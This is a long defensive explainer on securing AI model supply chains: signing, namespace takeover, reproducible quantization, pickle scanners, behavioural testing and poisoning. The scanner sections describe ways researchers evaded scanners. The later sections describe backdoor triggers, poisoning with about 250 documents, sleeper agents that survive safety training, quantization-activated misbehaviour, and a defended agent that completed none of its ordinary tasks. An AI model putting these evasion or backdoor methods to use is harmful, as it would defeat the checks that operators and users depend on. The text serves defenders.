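A signature protects only the files in its manifest. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what an attacker could do by changing only the files around the weights. They altered the wrapper (the code and templates that build prompts and format replies) and a settings file it reads. When the two files matched in a particular way, the wrapper added a harmless banner to the model's answer. They tried this with fifteen models, including some they could reach only through a company's servers.

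On the five models in the main test, the banner or other visible change appeared in 91% to 100% of cases with no defence, and in 75% to 82% when the weights were signed but the wrapper and settings file were not. This drop isn't good evidence that signing the weights gives partial protection. A signature on the weights shouldn't affect the wrapper, and Arif and colleagues attribute figures below 100% to how the software displayed, parsed or filtered the answers.

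Their remedy is to sign the whole bundle, including the wrapper and settings, and to verify it when the model runs. This follows from how signatures work rather than from a measurement. In their scenario, a malicious developer republishes a good model with altered files and could sign the altered bundle too, so the operator must insist on the original maker's signature or on some other approved copy.

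The OpenSSF format covers every file in the model's folder by default, including the chat template. Wrapper code often comes from elsewhere, such as a demo project that the operator's developers copied. The model maker's signature can't cover that code, so the operator has to review it and record its hash in the same numbered release as the model.

### Why a name is not an identity

Most code that fetches a model from Hugging Face identifies it by a name in the form author/model. Researchers at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the same name and upload a model under the old path (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*).

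If the owner deletes the account, downloads fail until someone registers the name again, so operators have some chance of noticing. A takeover after a transfer is harder to notice because downloads never fail. Suppose a small company sells its models to a larger one, moves them to the buyer's account and deletes its own. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so existing code keeps working. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the same code fetches the attacker's files.

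Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two commercial platforms that offer Hugging Face models for deployment, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They found models on both whose author accounts no longer existed. For each platform, they registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server, and deployed it through the platform. Each time they gained access to the environment running the model. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud, which reduced the possible damage.

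After the researchers' report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing authors and blocking their deployment. The researchers also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects, which Google's scans don't protect. These numbers measure exposure, and the two takeovers were demonstrations. The researchers removed their code from the Vertex AI model afterwards.

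Pinning a commit prevents a pipeline from downloading the wrong model from an attacker's new repository. Git computes a commit's identifier from the files and their history, so the attacker's repository won't contain the commit that the operator asked for. The download fails, and the operator can fall back on the copy in its internal registry.

Private models have a related problem. If a company keeps a package in its own registry and someone publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number in a public registry, badly configured software may choose the public one. A Sigstore log alone wouldn't reveal the mistake because, as McCann notes, it records who signed a file but not which registry delivered it. McCann proposes that each registry add its own signature and that users pin which registry may supply which names. None of the eight package systems in McCann's comparison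 enforces all of this. An operator who already requires a particular publisher's signature gets much of the same protection, since an impostor can't produce that signature.

### The conversion bot

Many models change format between the maker and the operator, and whoever converts them can alter them. Hugging Face once ran a public service that converted pickle weights to safetensors. Its bot then offered the new file to the model's owner in a pull request. Anyone could ask the service to convert any public model.

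In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model could take control of the conversion service and reach the bot's access token, because the service had to open a pickle file to convert it, and opening the file ran any code inside. An attacker could then have offered altered weights to any repository under the bot's name, or changed every model that other people converted afterwards. One safeguard checked that the new file's size was within 1% of the old one's, but the malicious code could switch that check off.

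The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some of its changes. HiddenLayer stopped before taking the token and found no sign of tampering in the popular Google model it discussed, so this was a serious weakness and not a known attack. Signing the bot's work wouldn't have helped, because the altered files would have carried the bot's genuine signature. A better check would have been for someone else to convert the same pickle file in isolation and compare the weights. Safetensors conversion normally copies them unchanged, so any difference would have been suspicious.

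### When the signed file is not the file that runs

Quantization makes that comparison much harder, because it is supposed to change the weights. The model's maker may sign the 16-bit files, but many people run a 4-bit GGUF copy made by someone else, and the maker's signature doesn't match that copy. The person who made the copy could sign it, even if they had altered it, so their signature would prove only who made it. To check that a copy is faithful, somebody has to repeat the quantization and compare the bytes.

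In October 2026, Liu and Tsai checked whether the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face each recorded everything needed to rebuild one of their files exactly (*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026). None of the 198 with usable files did, because the GGUF format has no place to record how the quantization program was built. For up to 148 of the 198, the original weights and any calibration data were available. Nineteen model cards named the version of llama.cpp, the program that did the quantization.

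Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. The published information was enough to rebuild one of them. With two more settings, they rebuilt seven of the eight exactly on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor.

One setting was the recipe, which specifies the precision of each array. Publishers often keep sensitive arrays at higher precision, but the file's label gives only the general type. For one small model with 23 published versions, using the label alone reproduced none of them, while using the full recipe reproduced all 23. The other setting controls whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. This can change the scaling factor for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers. Turning merging off made the results for one test model identical on both processors, with almost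 no effect on quality. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 10.750 instead of 10.744. As of September 2026, llama.cpp still left this setting at the compiler's default.

The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp, and none of six configurations reproduced it. The researchers also failed to recreate a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters. Using the publisher's text, they got values that typically differed from the originals by about 0.006%. That was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 arrays, so the publisher has to supply the calibration file itself.

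Operators cannot rely on statistical tests to accept small differences in a model's weights and reject large ones. Liu and Tsai found that up to about 2 million small, evenly scattered changes could go undetected among the 1.1 billion quantized weights of one model. A targeted attack needed far fewer. By slightly altering the numbers for a single token, they made the model output "hot" as the opposite of hot, and none of their three statistical tests detected the change. The attack worked on two of three prompts.

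Checking a random sample is no substitute either. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks, and the operator rebuilds k blocks chosen at random, the chance of finding an altered one is at least

1 − e^(−km/N).

If 1,000 of a file's million blocks have been altered, an operator who checks 3,000 at random has a 95% chance of catching the attack. The operator would have to check 950,000 to have the same chance of catching a single altered block.

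The researchers therefore propose that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest listing the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the tokenizer and template, and the program's version and build settings. Independent volunteers or companies would rebuild the quantized file and publish the result in a public log, so most users could check the log instead of rebuilding the file themselves. The tests cover a few small and medium-sized models, one quantization program and mostly one publisher, so the manifest may need to include more settings. Exact rebuilding also can't expose a maker who prepares weights that behave badly only after quantization, because an honest rebuild reproduces the bad behaviour.

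The example operator avoids most of this work because it quantizes the maker's signed weights itself and knows every setting. If it repeats the conversion on a separate machine and gets the same hash, an attacker would have had to compromise both machines to alter the copy unnoticed.

### Who checks signatures, and what it costs

Some large publishers now sign their models. Nvidia signs the models in its NGC catalogue, IBM signs its Granite models, and HiddenLayer reports that Kaggle, Google's model hub, is adopting the OpenSSF format. But in July 2026, Kliukovkin found that operators still had to set up checks on downloaded models by hand. The closest thing to an automatic check was a Sigstore add-on, which Red Hat also distributes. It verifies files already on disk for the services that an operator has labelled, but it can't control the download and has no option for pinned hashes.

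Kliukovkin studied Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines, and KServe, a model-serving tool that runs on top of it. Kubernetes can check a container image's signature before the service starts, because the request can include the image's exact hash. KServe usually downloads a model from a hub or cloud storage later, after Kubernetes has approved a request that contains only the model's address. The files at that address can change in between, so only the component that downloads them can reliably check them.

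Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to that component. In strict mode, the service wouldn't start if the hash or signature were wrong, the signature were missing, or the checking program crashed. A second mode, for operators who are still introducing signatures, would only warn, and Kliukovkin says explicitly that it offers no protection. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July.

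Speed is a poor reason to skip hashing. Kliukovkin measured it with files the size of a 7-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 seconds | 37.0 minutes |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 seconds | 37.0 minutes |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 seconds | 56.8 minutes |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time because the processor can hash data faster than it arrives. Hashing afterwards means reading the whole file from disk again, which added 53% to the time for the larger model. The test machine had a fairly slow disk, so hashing might take a larger share of the time on faster hardware. The measurements leave out the time needed to check the signature itself, which shouldn't depend on the model's size.

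The same study found that packaging a model as a container image makes it easier to verify and, after the first delivery, faster to start. Kubernetes can check the image's signature like any other image's, and it keeps a copy on each machine. Starting another copy of a 140 GB model on a machine that already had the image took 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes to download it again from storage. The first delivery was slower, at 76 minutes instead of 39. Kliukovkin wrote the KServe code for the container-image method, but has published the test software and data so that others can repeat the comparison.

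A check at download time also can't detect later changes. If the serving program restarts without a new download, it reads the same files again without verifying them. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue in *Sentry* for checking a model every time it loads, partly because an insider could alter it on the operator's own disk. Their software hashes the weights on the graphics processor, after they have reached its memory. This was up to 269 times faster than hashing on the main processor with SHA-3, but at most 30 times faster with SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for. The largest model they tested has 1.6 billion parameters, compared with the chatbot's 30 billion.

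## Experiments on scanners for malicious code in model files

A model can carry its maker's genuine signature and still run harmful code when it loads. After checking the signature, the pipeline therefore scans the model for malicious code. Most experiments on such scans use files in the pickle format, which can run code when opened.

Pickle is becoming less common in new models, but older models that use it are still heavily downloaded. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined every Hugging Face repository with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 9.3%.

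### Why opening a pickle can run code

The instructions in a pickle file run on a small virtual machine inside Python. Most build ordinary data, but a few can import a function by name, call it, or change an existing object.

The format needs these instructions because some objects are too complicated to store as plain data. A programmer can specify a function that rebuilds such an object, and Python writes the function's name and inputs into the file. Loading the file calls the function. An attacker can write in the name of a different function, such as one that runs operating-system commands, and the virtual machine calls that instead, before the model has answered any prompts. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, so the user may not notice the attack.

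Harmless models also import functions, so a scanner can't reject every file that does. Most of the libraries that Kellas and colleagues studied need only three to five imports, but models from Ultralytics, a popular object-detection library, use 63. Attackers can also use some of the functions that harmless models import.

### Four kinds of defence

A static scanner reads a model file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they import with a list. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, flags functions that are on its list, while Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, flags functions that aren't on its list. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has a list of forbidden functions and a list of allowed ones. Hugging Face leaves users to judge any function on neither list, and Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Art of Hide and Seek*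 that many users don't know enough about security to do so.

PyTorch's weights-only loading mode, the default since version 2.6, blocks any import outside a short list. This doesn't depend on detecting attacks, but it also blocks harmless models that need other functions. Some libraries, such as the text-analysis library flair, turn the mode off so that their models will load.

PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, generates a policy for each library in advance, based on what the library's models should need. It starts with the code that defines the model and follows each type of object the model can contain, noting which functions rebuild it. The policy typically allows a file to import several hundred classes and functions but to call only about 61. If a file imports anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inactive placeholder and raises an error only if the model tries to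 use it. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, but the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand.

A dynamic scanner loads the model on an isolated machine and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. ModelTracer raises an alarm at a short list of suspicious calls. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-MOAT, which instead lists what each framework normally does while loading or running a model and treats anything else as suspect. The lists come from observing about 1,600 harmless models and contain only 27 different entries across PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow.

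### How the defences compare on the same files

Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones:

| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Watches the file run | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch weights-only | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
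| PickleBall | Policy for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

Of the nine attacks ModelScan missed, five used functions that weren't on its list, and three loaded the harmful part from elsewhere. ModelTracer did badly because it doesn't flag reading or writing files as suspicious.

The rejection rates depend heavily on which models are in the sample. All 95 models that PyTorch refused came from four of the 16 libraries. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 came from two object-detection libraries whose files refer to the same code by inconsistent names. An operator who runs only text models might see far fewer rejections than the table shows. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 15.4% had at least one file that PyTorch's mode would refuse.

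The miss rates may understate how often the scanners miss malicious models. Of the 84 malicious models in the sample, researchers had already found 82 on Hugging Face with their own scanners, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two to evade detection. The sample leaves out malicious models that nobody has found, which could be harder to detect.

Digregorio and colleagues later tested RE-MOAT on almost the same files and reported no errors. But they had first relabelled 21 of the malicious models as harmless, 18 of them because they only print a message. With the earlier labels, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious models, or 26.2%. The relabelling makes sense for a tool that looks for damage to the machine, since printing a message does none. But an operator would probably still want to reject a model rigged to run code.

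The evidence that RE-MOAT raises few false alarms is stronger. It flagged 23 of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. They didn't inspect the files it passed, so the test didn't measure how many malicious files it missed. They also excluded about 12% of the files they had collected because those files needed software that wasn't installed on the test machine. Missing software is a general problem with testing models by running them.

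RE-MOAT also caught all 31 attacks that the researchers assembled from known techniques and flaws in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Several of these don't use pickle, and some act only when the model answers a prompt. A scanner that checks lists of pickle functions would have no rule for them.

### How researchers got past the scanners

Liu and colleagues looked systematically for gaps in four scanners and found three kinds:

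- **Packaging.** Frameworks can find a pickle inside various archives and compressed files. The researchers identified 22 such routes in five frameworks, and no scanner covered 19 of them.
- **Errors.** A malformed file can crash a scanner but still run its code when a user loads it. Seven of nine such files got past all four scanners.
- **Unlisted functions.** Many ordinary library functions contain a dangerous operation somewhere inside. The researchers found 133 that an attacker could use, and 89% of them got past even the best scanner.

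They used program analysis and a language model to find the functions largely automatically. Attackers could do the same, but a scanner's developers have to add each function to the list after somebody reports it.

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) tested three more kinds of attack. One calls a function in an obscure package that the victim has to install. Another calls code in a separate file supplied with the model. The third gets the victim to install a package that replaces a trusted part of Python, so that a name on the allowed list refers to the attacker's code. The researchers put each attack into 1,000 real models. They also tested the scanners on 3,000 harmless models and on 85 malicious ones that an earlier study had found on Hugging Face.

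| Tool | Obscure package detected (of 1,000) | Separate file detected (of 1,000) | Replaced module detected (of 1,000) | Earlier malicious models detected (of 85) | False alarms (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 85 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch weights-only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 85 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 63 | 0 |

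Fickling caught every malicious model but also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so an operator could learn almost nothing from its alarms. The replaced-module attack got past PyTorch's restricted loader in 961 of 1,000 cases, and in all 1,000 after a small change. When the researchers uploaded sample models to Hugging Face, this attack also got past all five scanners there, though the site's version of PickleScan marked the other two attacks as suspicious.

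These numbers overstate the danger of the replaced module, which works only if the victim installs the attacker's package. Installing a package already gives its author a chance to run code on the machine, so the attacker hardly needs the model. Still, some users install whatever packages a model's page lists. Of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, 31 include a list of packages to install. The broadband operator's pipeline doesn't follow a model's instructions to install packages, which stops this attack before any scanner runs.

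PickleScan and ModelScan may also raise false alarms. Pradhan and colleagues' sample would tend to miss these, because they chose harmless models that Hugging Face's scanners, which include versions of the same two tools, hadn't flagged. In a different sample, Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25.1%. These included all 21 files in their collection that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe".

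Malicious code can also evade dynamic scanners by checking whether it is running on a test machine and doing nothing if so. In a small trial with one model for each attack, Pradhan and colleagues found that ModelTracer missed such code in two of three cases. RE-MOAT has no protection against this trick, but its developers say they know of no malicious model in circulation that uses it.

### Which gaps the developers closed

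Some fixes followed quickly. For example, PickleScan had missed harmful code in files that contain several pickles one after another, so its developers changed it to read such files. In the July 2026 tests, PickleScan caught all five samples of this attack, while ModelScan still missed all five.

The response to Liu and colleagues' findings was slower. Nvidia, Keras, Protect AI and PickleScan's developers acknowledged them, and Protect AI paid a $6,000 reward. But when Pradhan and colleagues tested 57 models that used the unlisted functions, PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan none. Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loader stopped all 57. Hugging Face's hosted scanners may detect more than the free versions, since two of them caught the one sample the researchers checked there.

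The packaging gap was also still open in October 2026, when Qin and colleagues reported that ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not scan any of their samples that exploited it. If a scanner reports the failed scan, a pipeline that stops on failures will block the file. A pipeline that accepts any file that triggers no warning would let it in.

Pradhan and colleagues wrote patches to defend against their own attacks by checking whether anyone has tampered with Python's standard modules. The patches improved both PyTorch's loader and Fickling in their tests. The researchers said they would report the attacks to PyTorch, Hugging Face and Trail of Bits, so the patches are proposals that users do not yet have.

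Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, to avoid the weaknesses of fixed lists. It simulates the pickle machine without carrying out any dangerous step, then classifies each imported function by how the file uses it. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it detected every malicious one and had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. These are the best results of any static scanner in this section, but they come from its developers' test set, and nobody has yet published an attempt to evade it.

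### What a clean scan is worth

PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of the 85 malicious models from Hugging Face and none of the 3,000 that researchers built to get past scanners. Neither result shows how many real attacks they would stop. The 85 models had already been found, so they may be unusually easy to detect, and no experiment shows how often attackers use the techniques in the 3,000. Similarly, a bypass rate of 89% is the share of the researchers' chosen functions that worked and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

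Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let p be the share of files that are malicious, m the share of malicious files that the scanner misses, and f the share of harmless files that it flags. The chance that a file is malicious even though the scan was clean is

pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose 3 files in 10,000 are malicious, roughly the share that RE-MOAT flagged on Hugging Face. With ModelScan's rates from the PickleBall test (a miss rate m of 0.107 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.063), a clean scan lowers the chance that a file is malicious from about 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 29,000. That is a worthwhile improvement for a check that takes little effort. But if the attacker uses a technique that the scanner always misses, m is 1 and the chance stays at about 1 in 3,000. A clean scan is therefore good evidence that a file contains no careless or copied attack, but almost no evidence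 that it is safe from an attacker who first tested it on the same scanner. Such testing is easy because most of these scanners are free to download.

By the same figures, ModelScan would catch about 27 of the 30 malicious files in 100,000 but also flag some 6,300 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 240 would be real. With DITTO's reported rates, it would be one in 24. An engineer who has investigated 200 false alarms is likely to start ignoring alarms or to switch off the exit code that stops the pipeline.

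### Loaders that promised safety without pickle

One way to avoid these problems is to stop using pickle. Keras, a popular framework, and Skops, a library for sharing models made with the scikit-learn toolkit, both describe a model in JSON, a plain-text data format, and advertise secure loading. JSON can't run code by itself, but the loader has to turn the names in the file into working Python objects. If it doesn't check a name properly, that name can refer to a dangerous function.

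Digregorio and colleagues found the six flaws mentioned earlier by reading the source code of these two tools. With Hugging Face's permission, they then uploaded working examples to see how the hub would label them. They did this several weeks after the flaws became public and did not try to disguise the files.

| Tool | What went wrong | Fixed in version | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|---|
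| Keras | A model could name a function from outside Keras as one of its layers | 3.9 | Unsafe |
| Keras | A model could use Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off | 3.11.3 or earlier | None; one scan never finished |
| Keras | Safe mode silently did nothing for an older file format | 3.11.3 | Unsafe |
| Skops | The loader checked an object's type but not which of its functions the model used | 0.12.0 | Safe |
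| Skops | The loader checked a function's full name but then ignored part of it | 0.12.0 | Safe |
| Skops | The tool that writes model cards opened unfamiliar files with an unrestricted, pickle-based loader | 0.13.0 | Unsafe |

The Keras flaws show how hard it is to make such a loader safe. The developers fixed the first flaw by limiting models mostly to Keras's own code, but the researchers then found an attack that used that code. When the researchers reported the third flaw, Google's security team declined to fix it and said that safe mode wasn't reliable enough to count as a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code," the team wrote. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw. While testing RE-MOAT, the researchers found another type of layer that bypassed safe mode. The Keras team confirmed that it already knew about this problem.

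The fixes help only operators who install them. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

### Safety labels and how far people trust them

The two malicious Skops models got a "Safe" label because none of Hugging Face's scanners supported the format, even though Hugging Face had introduced it. The hub shows the most serious result that any scanner returns, so a file that no scanner understands looks the same as one that passed inspection. PickleScan failed in a similar way because it relied on the file's extension. It detected a malicious pickle with a usual extension such as `.pkl` but reported "not a pickle" when the researchers renamed the same file to end in `.skops`.

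Showing the most serious result from any scanner catches more attacks. Protect AI had added a rule for the first Keras flaw after the researchers published it, and only its scanner detected the flaw, but that was enough for an "Unsafe" label. The approach also repeats every scanner's false alarms, and two harmless Keras models with a custom layer were labeled "Unsafe" too. The test involved only about a dozen files, and the hub may have improved its scanners since, so the results are better evidence of how the labels can fail than of how often they do.

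Digregorio and colleagues also asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would feel loading a shared model. They showed respondents short pieces of code with a security setting switched off and then on, without mentioning that the survey was about security. The results cover only the 53 of 62 respondents who had experience of sharing or loading models.

| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about malicious code, off | Worried about malicious code, on |
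|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 | 8 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 | 13 |

Respondents gained more confidence from Keras's safe mode than from PyTorch's weights-only mode, although Keras's has the weaker record. Some increase in comfort is reasonable for both, since both block attacks. But researchers got past Keras's safe mode in several ways, while PyTorch's mode stopped every malicious model in the PickleBall test. The name may be part of the reason, since "safe" promises protection and "weights only" only describes what is loaded. Respondents also learned from the survey that PyTorch's setting requires them to get the model's code separately, which may have worried them.

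Of the 53 respondents, 39 said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face. Respondents came from social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. The survey also measured how people felt about loading a model, not what they do at work.

### What safetensors removes, and what it leaves

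Safetensors is more restrictive than Keras or Skops because it doesn't describe a whole model, so the file can't name a function for the loader to call. This prevents the attack used in nearly all the experiments above, though several risks remain. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has also had independent security audits.

A repository with safetensors files can also contain other files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings, although the original models use safetensors. Meta's Llama 3.1 included a pickle copy of the weights as a backup. An operator who downloads the whole repository gets these files, and a program that looks for the wrong file name could open one.

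The separate code that builds the model is another risk. Digregorio and colleagues say that formats that store only weights shift the problem of trust to whoever supplies that code. If it comes from a well-known library, the operator already trusts it, though such libraries can also have flaws, as Diffusers and Transformers did in 2026. Converting the weights from pickle to safetensors achieves very little if the code comes from Python files in the model's repository.

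Attackers can also hide data in the weights themselves. *EvilModel*, a 2021 study, showed that an entire malicious program can fit inside a model's parameters without making the model noticeably worse, because the last few bits of each number have little effect on the model's answers. Using a single bit of each weight in a 7-billion-parameter model would give an attacker almost 900 MB of storage. But the hidden program can't start by itself. The attacker must already have code running on the machine to extract and run it, so the technique is mainly useful for getting a large file past a network filter.

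The broadband operator downloads only safetensors and JSON files and refuses Python scripts. This rule provided most of the protection. The clean scan after twenty minutes adds little, because these files have few places for the kind of code the scanner looks for. The scan is still worth running in case the rule fails, for example if somebody gives a pickle file the wrong extension. To catch such a file, the scanner has to check the contents and not just the name, as PickleScan's trouble with renamed files shows.

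When a model exists only as a pickle, the safest course is to open it once with PyTorch's weights-only mode, on an isolated machine with no network access or credentials, and save the weights as safetensors for later use. If the restricted loader refuses the file, somebody has to find out which function the file requires and why. Turning the restriction off because the scan was clean would mean relying on scanning, the weakest of the four defences.

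## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour in a model

The broadband operator's rule against pickle files and scripts keeps strangers' code off its machines, but a model stored as safetensors can still give harmful answers. To find them, the pipeline runs the model and checks its answers, a step called a behavioural gate.

### What a behavioural gate measures

A thorough gate covers at least four properties:

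| Property | Test | How software marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Questions with known answers | Compares the answers |
| Refusal | Harmful requests, mixed with harmless ones | A second model judges whether the first refused |
| Security of generated code | Programming tasks | An analyser such as GitHub's CodeQL looks for known kinds of flaw |
| Resistance to injected instructions | Tasks with an attacker's instruction in an email or web page | Checks whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's |

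Security scores mean little without a measure of usefulness, since a model that refuses everything would pass any refusal test. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that warns an agent against hidden instructions. The warning cut the attack's success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

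The pipeline compares a new version with the old one by giving both the same prompts and counting the answers that changed. If 200 of the operator's 2,000 answers change, the number that got worse will typically differ from the number that got better by about √200, or 14, through chance alone, which is the 0.7 points given earlier. A split of 96 better and 104 worse is therefore no evidence against the new version, but a split of 70 better and 130 worse would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If a second model marks the answers, the operator has to pin that model too, because a change in it could look like a change in the model under test.

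### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is still one in 1,000 requests, which for the broadband chatbot would mean up to 200 failures a day. The operator's refusal test has only 300 requests, so the upper bound is 1% for a model with no failures and nearly 4% for a model that just passes, with six failures.

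The tests also have to be independent. If someone writes 30 questions and has a program reword each one 100 times, the 3,000 results may be little more informative than 30 independent ones, in which case the bound rises to about 10%.

More seriously, the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Let q be the share of requests that contain a backdoor's trigger, s the failure rate on those requests, and b the failure rate on all the others. The overall rate is

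p = qs + (1 − q)b.

If no test prompt contains the trigger, the test measures only b. A model with b = 0 and s = 1 would pass every such test and then fail every time the attacker used the trigger. Testing on real customer conversations helps find triggers that customers type by accident, but an attacker who knows the trigger can send it even if no customer ever has.

Guessing the trigger is generally hopeless. A sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. A trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the triggers included a user's location (such as Reykjavik), a range of internet addresses, a language and a formal tone. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that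 need two or more triggers at once, so a test is much less likely to set one off by accident.

### How little poisoned data is enough

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without its maker knowing, by publishing poisoned text where the maker will collect training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

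In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models need more poisoned documents to learn a hidden behaviour. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

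Gibberish does little harm, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. But when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. The study doesn't show how easily an attacker could get 250 documents past a company's data filters.

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor but may not remove it. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor that switched the model's language faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In *MetaBackdoor*, a backdoor that leaked the operator's hidden instructions still worked about 40% of the time after the model had been trained on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one trained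 from a clean base, so the accuracy test did not reveal the backdoor.

Standard safety training can also fail to remove hidden behaviour, as Anthropic researchers found in 2024 when they trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only after a trigger. The review *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one form of adversarial training, which works on a model's internal activity, removed such behaviour more effectively without anyone knowing the trigger.

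### Behaviour that appears after quantization

Quantization can itself trigger hidden behaviour. Rounding turns a range of weights into the same stored value, so two different models can become nearly identical once quantized. An attacker can therefore train a model to misbehave, then retrain it to behave well while keeping most weights within the ranges that round to the misbehaving model's values. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated this with simple rounding methods.

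GGUF's popular formats are more complicated, because the converter chooses the scaling for a whole block of weights together and nobody can calculate the exact ranges in advance. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that estimated ranges are good enough. They prepared separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B to write insecure code, refuse harmless requests and mention McDonald's. These are the results for a common 4-bit format:

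| Test | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code with no detected flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Programming score (insecure-code version) | 37.9% | 39.1% | 36.5% |
| General knowledge score (insecure-code version) | 65.9% | 65.7% | 64.6% |

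At full precision, the insecure-code model looked safer than the original model. After quantization, its programming and knowledge scores fell only slightly, as an engineer would expect from rounding, so a pipeline that checked only accuracy would have accepted it. A code security test on the 4-bit model would have revealed the problem immediately.

In *All-in-One* (October 2026), Zhan, Egashira and colleagues reported an attack that is triggered by quantization, by pruning (deleting less important weights) or by merging with another model, so the attacker doesn't need to guess what the user will do to the model. They tested four models, three kinds of bad behaviour and 13 ways of altering the weights. Before any alteration, the bad behaviour appeared in at most 6% of answers. Afterwards, it appeared in at least 20% of answers in 137 of the 156 combinations.

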